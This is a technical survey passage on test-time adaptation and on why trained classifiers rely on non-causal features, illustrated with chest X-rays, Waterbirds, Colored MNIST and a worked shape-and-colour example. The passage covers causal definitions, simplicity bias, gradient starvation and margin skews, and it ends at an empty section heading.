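# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift and models' reliance on non-causal features

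## Distribution shift and adaptation at test time

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually make one by training a neural network on labelled examples, then apply it to new inputs that they hope resemble those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test-time adaptation methods respond to such a shift during use by changing the trained model or its outputs, using only the new inputs, without their labels or the original training data.

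How much a shift harms a model's performance depends on what the model relied on before the shift. Chest X-rays are a well-documented case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana.

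In the pooled data, the hospital a film came from was a strong cue for pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and only 1.2% of the NIH films. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. A network can learn this cue, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the films from each. Within a single hospital, where the cue is useless, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The 0.931 was therefore not a good measure of how well the network read lungs. The Indiana figure is probably a better measure, though an imprecise one, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia.

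Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled version in which they drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, held the overall rate of pneumonia fixed, and varied how the cases were divided between the two. A tenfold difference in rates raised the AUC on new films from the same hospitals but not on films from Indiana. They caution that they could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. Not every transfer failed, since a network trained only on NIH films did about as well in Indiana (0.725) as on new NIH films (0.750).

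The hospital's mark on the film is a non-causal feature, one that predicts the label in the training data only through an association that can change elsewhere, called a spurious correlation. Medical imaging has many other such features, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting them, lists scanner models, chest drains, rulers and the letters that mark left and right on a film.

### The parts of a classifier

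Most of the methods in this field act on a particular part of the network, so the parts need names. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, use a standard division. A feature extractor g, which is every layer of the network except the last, turns an input x into a vector z of d numbers. This vector is the representation. The last layer is linear and stores one vector of the same length for each class, the class prototype qⱼ. The dot product z · qⱼ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) is the logit, or score, of class j. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities:

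p(class j | x) = exp(z · qⱼ) / Σₖ exp(z · qₖ)

The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Many networks also add a constant to each logit, which changes nothing important here.

With two classes, +1 and −1, the prediction depends only on the difference between the prototypes. The log-odds of class +1, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of class −1, equal z · (q₊ − q₋), and their sign gives the prediction. A feature of the input can therefore affect the prediction only if z encodes it and the two prototypes differ in the direction that encodes it. For example, z could encode a hospital's mark without affecting the prediction if the last layer gave the mark no weight.

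### Kinds of shift

The source distribution is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), from which the training data were drawn. The target distribution is the joint distribution of the data the model is used on. A joint distribution factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and shifts are usually named after the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a clinic might buy a scanner that makes darker films, while the correct diagnosis for any given film stays the same. The model can still fail because it was not trained on dark films. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of its training inputs.

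Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays fixed. During a bad winter, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on a chest X-ray as it did in summer. If the model's probabilities were accurate before the shift, one can correct them by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Estimating the new frequencies without labels is the hard part.

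A change in a spurious correlation is harder to handle. The class frequencies and the appearance of each class's defining features can stay the same while the relation between a non-causal feature and the label changes. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. It does well on such photographs by classifying the landscape, but fails on cows at the beach. For the whole image, p(y | x) has changed, because a blurry animal on sand was very likely a camel in the source data but is not in beach photographs. The learned rule is therefore wrong even for inputs that resemble the source data.

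Real shifts combine these types. The rate of pneumonia was lower in Indiana than in the pooled hospitals, the patients differed in age, and the link between hospital and disease disappeared.

### What a method may use

Researchers classify responses to distribution shift by the data each one needs. Domain generalisation uses no target data. The developer trains on labelled data from one or more sources, aiming for a model that will still work after a shift, and then deploys it. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs at the same time, so that training can compare the two. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, note that this requirement can be prohibitive where the source data are private, as medical records are. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network, for example, does not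 receive the patient records used to train it.

Test-time adaptation needs only the trained network and the target inputs. Liang and colleagues divide it by how those inputs arrive. In the online form, inputs come in small batches, and the method sees each batch once and carries what it learned over to the next. In another form, the method restarts from the original model for every batch or every input, so a bad update cannot affect later predictions, but the method also cannot build on earlier inputs. A third form, which many papers call source-free domain adaptation, collects the entire unlabelled target set and passes over it many times before predicting anything, so it suits stored data better than settings that need predictions as inputs arrive. The area has grown quickly, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao, 2024) covers more than 400 recent papers.

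### Datasets and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can almost completely hide a model's reliance on a non-causal feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. The label is the type of bird, and the background is the non-causal feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that misclassified all 56 would lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

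Sagawa and colleagues split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and non-causal feature, and compute accuracy within each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these. A model trained with empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary method of minimising average loss on the source data, reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images but only 60.0% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is a useful measure because, if a shift changes only how common each group is, accuracy on the target is a weighted average of the group accuracies and cannot fall below the worst of them. This guarantee may not hold if the data within a group also changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species inside the smallest Waterbirds group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing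 methods dropped notably.

The same problem occurs in CivilComments, a text dataset where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. In the training data, toxicity correlates with the mention of certain demographic groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included the dataset in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. After ordinary training, they measured 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst combination of demographic mention and toxicity.

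Camelyon17, also in WILDS, consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, labelled by whether they contain tumour. Training uses three of the hospitals and the final test uses another, whose slides differ mainly in staining. Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital, with a spread of five or six points between repeated runs. Koh and colleagues warn that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of the shift, since one hospital's images may just be harder than another's. All the test patches come from one hospital, which favours adaptation. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports gains on Camelyon17 from training on the model's own predictions, but none on two other WILDS datasets whose test images mix many domains. The paper gives this mixing as a likely explanation.

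CheXpert is a collection of about 224,000 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 findings that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. It also includes the patients' sex and age, which researchers can use to form groups.

Three further datasets are variations on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 object classes. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other artificial damage to the original test images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 of the classes. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs collected years later by the original procedure. None was built around one known spurious correlation, so they test adaptation in general more than reliance on a particular feature.

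Colored MNIST was designed specifically to test whether models rely on a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the MNIST handwritten digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a model that recognises every digit scores only 75%. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, or environment, and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test set, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images got 73.0% on the test set.

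Artificial datasets make causes easy to isolate, but a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will work in practice. Koh and colleagues cite work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images.

### The shape-and-colour example

Colored MNIST reduces to two binary features, an abstraction that *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls the "Two-Bit environment". With fixed numbers, it is small enough to work through by hand. The arithmetic that follows is original.

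The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has a shape s and a colour c, each also +1 or −1. Shape equals the label 75% of the time in both source and target. Colour equals the label 85% of the time in the source (the average of the two Colored MNIST environments) and 10% of the time in the target. Shape and colour are independent given the label.

By Bayes' rule the log-odds of y = +1 are then a sum, with one term for each feature. A shape of +1 is three times as likely under label +1 as under label −1, so it adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and a shape of −1 subtracts the same amount. Colour adds or subtracts ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The equal class frequencies add nothing. The best possible source classifier therefore computes

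log-odds of +1 = 1.10 s + 1.73 c

In terms of prototypes, the representation is z = (s, c), and q₊ − q₋ = (1.10, 1.73).

Since 1.73 is larger than 1.10, the sum always has the same sign as c. Shape therefore affects the classifier's confidence but never its choice of label. Across the four possible cases, the winning label gets a probability of 94% when the two features agree and 65% when they conflict.

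| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of source | Share of target | Source classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 63.75% | 7.5% | right |
| no | yes | 21.25% | 2.5% | right |
| yes | no | 11.25% | 67.5% | wrong |
| no | no | 3.75% | 22.5% | wrong |

The source classifier scores 85% in the source and 10% in the target. A classifier that used shape alone would score 75% in both. One that reversed the source's association between colour and label would do better in the target, at 90%, but would score 15% in the source.

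The groups are the four combinations of label and colour. The source classifier gets every input right in the two groups where colour matches the label and every input wrong in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0% even on source data, where its average accuracy is 85%. A classifier that uses only shape has 75% accuracy in all four groups.

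## What "non-causal feature" means

In the shape-and-colour example, both features predict the label in the source data, and colour predicts it better, so the source data alone give no reason to distrust colour. The reason to distrust it is that the makers of Colored MNIST chose how often colour would match the label, and chose a different rate for the test set. The shape of a digit, by contrast, follows from which digit it is.

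### Neighbouring terms

"Spurious" describes an association, while "non-causal" describes a feature. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) treat spuriousness as a judgement that an analyst has to make for each application. For example, a film's genre may be a reasonable clue to the sentiment of its reviews in one application but not in another.

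An association is unstable if it differs between the distributions being compared. A non-causal feature can have a stable association. For example, a hospital's mark keeps predicting pneumonia as long as the model is used only in the same two hospitals. The association between a disease and its own signs can also be unstable. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of illness, so the same disease looks different from place to place.

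An irrelevant feature adds nothing to the prediction of the label, even in the source data. If colour matched the label half the time, its weight in the best source classifier would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, similarly define an unbiased dataset as one in which the features that reveal a patient's demographic group add no information about the label once one knows the features that the disease produces.

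A nuisance is any factor that affects the input but is not what the model should predict, such as the lighting in a photograph. It becomes a non-causal feature when it also correlates with the label.

Whether a feature is causal doesn't depend on how easy it is to see. The letter that marks left and right on an X-ray is obvious but non-causal, while a shadow too faint for a radiologist to notice may be a direct effect of the disease. Jones and Glocker trained networks to identify patients' sex and got an AUC of 0.98 from CheXpert's chest X-rays but only 0.64 from photographs of the retina. Those figures measure how easily a network could use a patient's sex, not whether it should.

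### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a graph of what generates what, together with a rule for each variable. Arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. In the standard form, which Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, set out, each variable is a function of its direct causes and of its own random noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another. One such model of the shape-and-colour example has three rules:

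- y is +1 or −1, by the toss of a fair coin.
- s equals y with probability 0.75 and −y otherwise.
- c equals y with probability 0.85 and −y otherwise.

The target distribution has the same first two rules, but the third uses 0.10 instead of 0.85. The model also gives the result of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable by hand. For example, repainting an image overrides the third rule but does not change y or s. Correlations alone do not give this information. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate, but adding storks would not raise it.

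In this model the label causes the colour, as it does in Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST. The name "non-causal" is therefore slightly misleading, since the feature may well have a causal link to the label. The important property is that the rule linking the two can change.

A different graph can produce exactly the same data. Suppose the images come in batches, each with a single label and a single colour, and 85% of source images come from batches where the two match. The batch now causes both the label and the colour, with no arrow between them, but every percentage is the same as before. Jones and colleagues make the general point that one can always construct opposing causal models that fit a given training set equally well, with the same method appropriate under one and inappropriate under the other. Calling a feature non-causal therefore always relies on some knowledge from outside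 the data.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish two directions of prediction. In causal prediction the input is a cause of the label, and in anti-causal prediction it is an effect. They give handwriting as an example of anti-causal prediction, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Diagnosis from X-rays is usually anti-causal too, because pneumonia produces the cloudy patches on the film. The features a doctor would want the network to use are effects of the label, so a "causal feature" need not be a cause of anything.

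To tell causal from anti-causal prediction, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest in *Causality matters in medical imaging* asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so predicting the biopsy result from the photograph is anti-causal. The edit could change the verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" that a dermatologist reaches by looking at the photograph, so predicting that verdict is causal. Labels taken from radiologists' reports, such as CheXpert's, are harder to classify because, as Castro and colleagues point out, the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

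The direction of prediction matters because of an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues call independence of mechanism and input. Under this assumption, the process that turns a cause into its effect, p(effect | cause), carries no information about how common each cause is, and either can change without the other. So in causal prediction, where x causes y, p(y | x) should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes (covariate shift). In anti-causal prediction, where y causes x, p(x | y) should stay the same when the class frequencies change (label shift), but p(y | x) has to change.

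The causal direction between inputs and label also affects what a model can learn from unlabeled inputs. If the inputs cause the label, their distribution contains no information about p(y | x), so in principle collecting more of them doesn't help. If the label causes the inputs, their clusters may carry information about the classes. Schölkopf and colleagues derive this for a single cause and a single effect with no hidden common cause, so their argument does not by itself cover data with a spurious correlation.

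### Three definitions in use

Liu and colleagues assume that causal factors X_C and non-causal factors X_NC together generate the input, and that only X_C has a causal relation to the label. Both p(y | X_C) and p(X_C) stay fixed between source and target, and the shift comes from a change in p(X_NC).

Taken literally, this definition misses the shape-and-colour example. With shape as X_C and colour as X_NC, none of the three distributions changes:

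| | Source | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape is +1 | 50% | 50% |
| Label equals shape | 75% | 75% |
| Colour is +1 | 50% | 50% |
| Label equals colour | 85% | 10% |
| Shape equals colour | 67.5% | 30% |

Half the images have each colour before and after the shift, yet the source classifier fails in the target domain because the relation between colour and the label has changed. In the unlabelled inputs, this change affects only how often shape and colour agree, not the distribution of either one. "Shift in the non-causal factors" is thus too narrow unless it includes a shift in how those factors relate to everything else. Liu and colleagues presumably intend the broader reading, since they describe non-causal features as having inconsistent or spurious correlations with the label.

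In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) assume that each input has separate underlying factors. They sort these factors into four groups by the sign of their correlation with the label in the training data and in the test data, without using a causal graph. Factors with a positive correlation in both, such as an object's shape, are "CPR" factors (commonly positively correlated). Factors with a positive correlation in training but a zero or negative one at test, such as a background, are "TRAP" factors (train-time only positively correlated). The other two groups have a zero or negative correlation in training.

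Colour in the running example is a TRAP factor because its correlation with the label goes from 0.70 to −0.80, while shape stays at 0.50. If colour instead matched the label 60% of the time in the target, its correlation would be 0.20, still positive, and it would join shape in the CPR group. The source classifier, which always follows colour, would still drop from 85% to 60% accuracy, well below the 75% available from shape. A definition based on sign therefore misses a correlation that weakens without reversing. It also depends on the particular test set, so a feature can change groups when the model moves to another hospital. Lee and colleagues need the definition only to explain when a confident prediction is a bad guide for adaptation, and the sign at test time is a sensible criterion for that purpose. Using it to sort features in practice would require test labels.

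*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which a hidden variable U, such as a hospital's location, influences both the label y and a nuisance factor z. The label and the nuisance factor together generate the input x. The distribution of U may differ between source and target, which changes p(y, z), but p(x | y, z) stays fixed. For example, X-rays of patients with the same disease status and age group should look the same on average everywhere, even if the mix of patients differs.

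The running example fits this model exactly. The batches described earlier correspond to U, and the share of images with label +1 and colour +1 falls from 42.5% to 5%, while images with a given label and colour have the same mix of shapes as before. The model excludes other kinds of shift, however. Sun and colleagues say their method, which adjusts predictions to the new p(y, z), is unlikely to help with covariate shift that a change in y and z does not capture, such as the effect of a new scanner.

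### Counterfactual invariance

The definitions so far concern distributions. Veitch and colleagues start from individual inputs and a common way to test language models, which is to change a part of the text that should not matter and check whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not affect how a model judges a review's sentiment.

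Let Z be the information that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had Z taken the value z with all else equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. This amounts to using only the part of the input that Z does not affect. In the running example, with Z as colour, a classifier that uses only shape is counterfactually invariant. The source classifier is as far from it as possible, since flipping the colour always flips its answer.

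An invariant classifier can discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Part of the association is an accident of the data. If book reviews tend to be positive, and people who buy books are more likely to click "helpful", then sentiment will predict helpful votes. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Because sentiment affects the level of detail, an invariant classifier cannot use that detail either.

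They call the association between Y and Z purely spurious when this complication is absent. The condition is that Y is independent of X given Z and X⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect. In other words, once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the input gives no more information about the label. The running example meets this condition trivially because its input consists only of shape and colour.

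Pure spuriousness matters for what invariance can guarantee. Veitch and colleagues consider targets that keep the causal graph and the class frequencies and differ from the source only in a hidden common cause or in how examples were selected. For anti-causal data they prove that the invariant classifier with the lowest source loss also has the lowest loss in such a target, among invariant classifiers. It need not be the best classifier overall. If the association is purely spurious, and no value of Z completely determines the label, it also has the lowest worst-case loss over all these targets. (For causal prediction the proofs need further assumptions.)

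We never observe the same input with two values of Z, so we can only test for consequences of invariance, which depend on the causal direction. In anti-causal data, an invariant classifier's predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label. In causal data where a hidden common cause links Y and Z, they are independent of Z across all examples. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a classifier worse. In the running example, shape agrees with colour in 67.5% of source images, so requiring independence across all examples would penalise the shape-only classifier. Veitch and colleagues found that in product reviews with an anti-causal structure, penalising dependence on sentiment across all examples made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

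### Hard cases

Liu and colleagues count colour as a causal feature for recognising strawberries, but acknowledge that the image alterations they use to find non-causal features also change colour. Ripe strawberries are red because of how they grow, and this holds for photographs taken anywhere, but a pencil drawing of a strawberry can be grey. Colour is therefore a less reliable clue when the target data include drawings. One of their results is consistent with this: removing the directions in the model's representation that random colour changes affect most lowered accuracy on the photographs of ImageNet-V2 from 62.97% to 61.88%, but barely changed it on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R (41.83% to 41.78%). However, this is only one comparison on each dataset, and the alterations change the colour of every object, including objects such as cars that are hard to identify by colour.

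Laboratories dye tissue slides so that cells show up under a microscope, and the shade depends on the laboratory's procedure, which a tumour does not influence. The shade predicts the label in the source data only if tumours are more common in slides from some training hospitals than from others. If they are equally common, the shade is only a nuisance, but a model may still fail at a new hospital because its training data did not include that hospital's shade. Liu and colleagues' definition, which involves a change in p(X_NC), describes this second case well. The dye also makes the tumour's cells visible, so a paler stain changes the appearance of the features that a pathologist relies on, and it may not be possible to separate the shade from those features entirely.

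**Patient demographics.** Jones and colleagues compare two datasets in which a demographic attribute predicts disease. In brain scans, age predicts Alzheimer's disease because age is a real risk factor. In photographs of skin lesions, race predicts biopsy results because some groups have poorer access to dermatologists, which affects who appears in the data. Observational data alone are not enough to tell which causal structure is present. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the association would remain. By this test, a model should use signs of age when predicting Alzheimer's disease but ignore signs of race when predicting biopsy results.

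Ignoring a real difference in prevalence can lead to large errors. Suppose a finding on a scan is three times as likely in patients with a disease as in those without it, the same ratio as for the shape feature in the running example. In a group where half the patients have the disease, the finding raises the probability of disease to 75%. Where one patient in ten has it, the same finding raises the probability to only 25%. Sun and colleagues put "spurious" in quotation marks because the association can help with ambiguous inputs if the model uses the target's prevalence. Jones and Glocker prove that if test data come from the same distribution as training data, removing demographic information that ordinary training would have used always discards something relevant to the label.

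Liu and colleagues vary the non-causal content of comments in CivilComments by adding short sentences such as "This is a post about women and men." They assume that these sentences don't change a comment's toxicity. This is plausible for a neutral sentence added at the beginning or end, but less plausible for a change to the comment itself. For example, "They are all vermin" is toxic if "they" refers to a religious group and harmless if it refers to rats. The bare mention of a group is a non-causal feature, but the identity of the group can be part of what makes a comment toxic. The association between demographic terms and toxicity is therefore not purely spurious, and a classifier that ignored these terms would misjudge some comments.

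### The working definition

For a given task and a stated range of shifts, a feature is non-causal if it predicts the label in the source data only through a part of the data-generating process that may change in the target data. That part may be a hidden common cause, the way examples were selected, or a choice by whoever made the dataset. A feature is causal if the process that links it to the label stays fixed over the same range of shifts, whether the feature causes the label or the label causes the feature.

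For shape s and colour c, this means that p(s | y) is the same in source and target while p(c | y) may differ, whether or not the overall distribution of colour changes. Class frequencies stay fixed unless stated otherwise. Signs of age in a brain scan count as causal here if age still predicts the disease where the model is used. A new stain that never correlated with the label counts as covariate shift. A single attribute, such as a demographic term, can mix causal and non-causal information. The definition then applies to each part separately, and a method that removes the whole attribute also removes the causal part.

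## Why trained models rely on non-causal features

One common claim is that a non-causal feature improves predictions on the source data, so a model that fits those data as well as possible will use it. This follows almost directly from the definition of a non-causal feature. Another common claim, which is more surprising, is that networks use such a feature even when the causal feature alone would be enough. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain why.

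### When the non-causal feature lowers the loss

Classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the shape-and-colour example, the lowest possible average source loss is 0.35 using both features, 0.42 using only colour and 0.56 using only shape. Any classifier that minimises source loss will therefore put weight on colour. More source data would not change this, because these figures already assume unlimited data. On the target, the classifier with the lowest source loss does worse than the shape-only one, with a loss of 1.38 compared with an unchanged 0.56.

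*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, a trade-off between a model's test loss and its dependence on the spurious feature. Some dependence can improve performance on new data from the source distribution.

This accounts for Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, but not for Waterbirds, where the bird itself determines the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) points out that many earlier explanations assume the causal feature is only partly predictive, so they don't apply to cases like Waterbirds.

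To isolate the second claim, suppose that shape in the running example always matches the label, while colour still matches it 85% of the time. Colour now adds no information beyond shape, and a classifier that uses only shape can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing the weight on shape. If a trained model still relies on colour, the reason must be how training selects among the classifiers that fit the data.

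### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. It is a popular explanation of why networks generalise well, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) show in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make them ignore useful features. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, where the two classes alternate in bands along a line, needs several.

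Shah and colleagues built synthetic datasets that combine one simple feature with many slab features, where every feature predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network uses, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which breaks its link to the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of chance, while randomising all the slab features at once left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. When they removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the slab features, so the networks were able to learn them.

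The same happened with images made by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit alone, and changing the vehicle did not affect their predictions. Yet one of the networks, GoogLeNet, got 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles only.

In those experiments the simple feature was as predictive as the complex ones, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on the source distribution. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each slab feature still allowed 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes still used only the noisy feature and scored 94% to 95% on new source data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. This is strong evidence for the second claim, because the networks failed to learn a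 rule that was more accurate even without any shift.

However, the evidence comes from datasets built to have one very simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say researchers use such datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Extending the evidence to real data also requires assuming that spurious features tend to be simple, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. This is plausible for a hospital's mark on an X-ray but less obvious for the background of a photograph.

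### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when learning one feature slows or stops the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features hinder the learning of rarer ones. The effect comes from cross-entropy loss, which gives each example a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the model's score, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. At the start of training, p is about 0.5. If colour alone raises p to 0.95 for an example, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. Shape is learned from the same gradient, so it then receives a tenth of the original signal from that example.

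Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, make this precise. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

which means that strengthening i would weaken the final response to j. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when training couples the two. The proof applies to very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their parameters, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). "Feature" here means a direction in a matrix of the network's gradients, which need not match anything a person would call shape or colour.

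The theory suggests a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which limits how strongly the network can respond to the dominant feature and leaves room for it to learn others. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The decoupled network still used colour, since both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4% when Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading colour. But it was much less confident in its predictions from colour, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

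Another test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the non-causal feature is gender. Blond men make up about 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

These gains are weaker evidence for the mechanism than they look. In Colored MNIST, using colour lowers the source loss, so the experiment doesn't separate the two claims. Accuracy on the training data also fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. Pezeshki and colleagues report that they chose the method's settings for that task with access to the test environment. For CelebA, they used a variant with four settings to tune.

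Gradient starvation should be most severe when the non-causal feature is almost always right. If colour predicts the label in only 85% of examples, the other 15% keep producing large gradients against relying on colour, and the model can fit them only by using shape.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues look for the simplest tasks in which trained models still rely on a non-causal feature. In these tasks, a linear rule on the causal feature predicts the label perfectly, and the causal feature's distribution never changes. The non-causal feature has two values and is independent of the causal one given the label. These conditions rule out the two usual explanations, that the causal feature is noisy or that it is hard to learn.

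When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual losses approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs for long enough. This classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the modified shape-and-colour example, it has weight 1 on shape and 0 on colour, so the failure does not appear on this simplified dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference between this dataset and real data to two kinds of skew.

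**Geometric skew** arises because real examples vary in how clear they are, and a large group is likely to include harder ones than a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shape has a strength as well as a sign. The many images whose colour matches the label include some with a strength of only 0.2, while the few mismatched images all have a strength of at least 1. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to give the faintest image a score of 1. The max-margin solution also uses colour, with weight 5/3 on shape and 2/3 on colour, which reduces the length of the weight vector from 5 to 1.8. A faint image with the wrong colour then scores 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and is misclassified, even though its shape still determines the label.

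The general result compares two classifiers that use only causal features, one that fits just the minority examples and one that fits the whole training set. If r is the ratio of their weight lengths, the max-margin classifier's weight on a non-causal feature with values ±1 satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

As the correlation approaches 100%, the minority group shrinks, r approaches 0, and the lower limit approaches 1. Flipping the feature then subtracts about 2 from a score that may be only 1. When the groups are balanced, r is close to 1 and the upper limit is close to 0. Nagarajan and colleagues observe on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) that larger training sets need larger weights, but they don't prove why.

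The same reasoning helps explain a failure that involves no visible correlation. In one experiment, most of a set of cat and dog photographs were tinted blue and a few green, regardless of the label, and every test image was tinted green. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points.

**Statistical skew** affects all training, because training always stops after a finite time. In the modified example with no geometric skew, the first gradient step moves each feature's weight in proportion to its correlation with the label, which is 1 for shape and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for colour. Later steps have to reduce colour's weight relative to shape's, but by then the loss is small and so are the gradients. Under the closely related exponential loss, colour's weight settles near 0.87 while shape's grows logarithmically with training time. Colour's weight falls to a tenth of shape's after about 8,000 units of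 time (steps multiplied by step size), and to a twentieth only after about 48 million.

The classifier in this small example still gets every image right when the colour flips, because shape always has the larger weight. Its weight on colour can cause errors if some shapes are faint or the test colours are stronger than those in training.

To test statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one in which the non-causal feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new examples, so it changes the frequencies but not the geometry. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the non-causal feature on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two skews appear to account for every failure of linear models on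 these easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect failures to have other causes in harder tasks and deeper networks.

### Overparameterisation and minority groups

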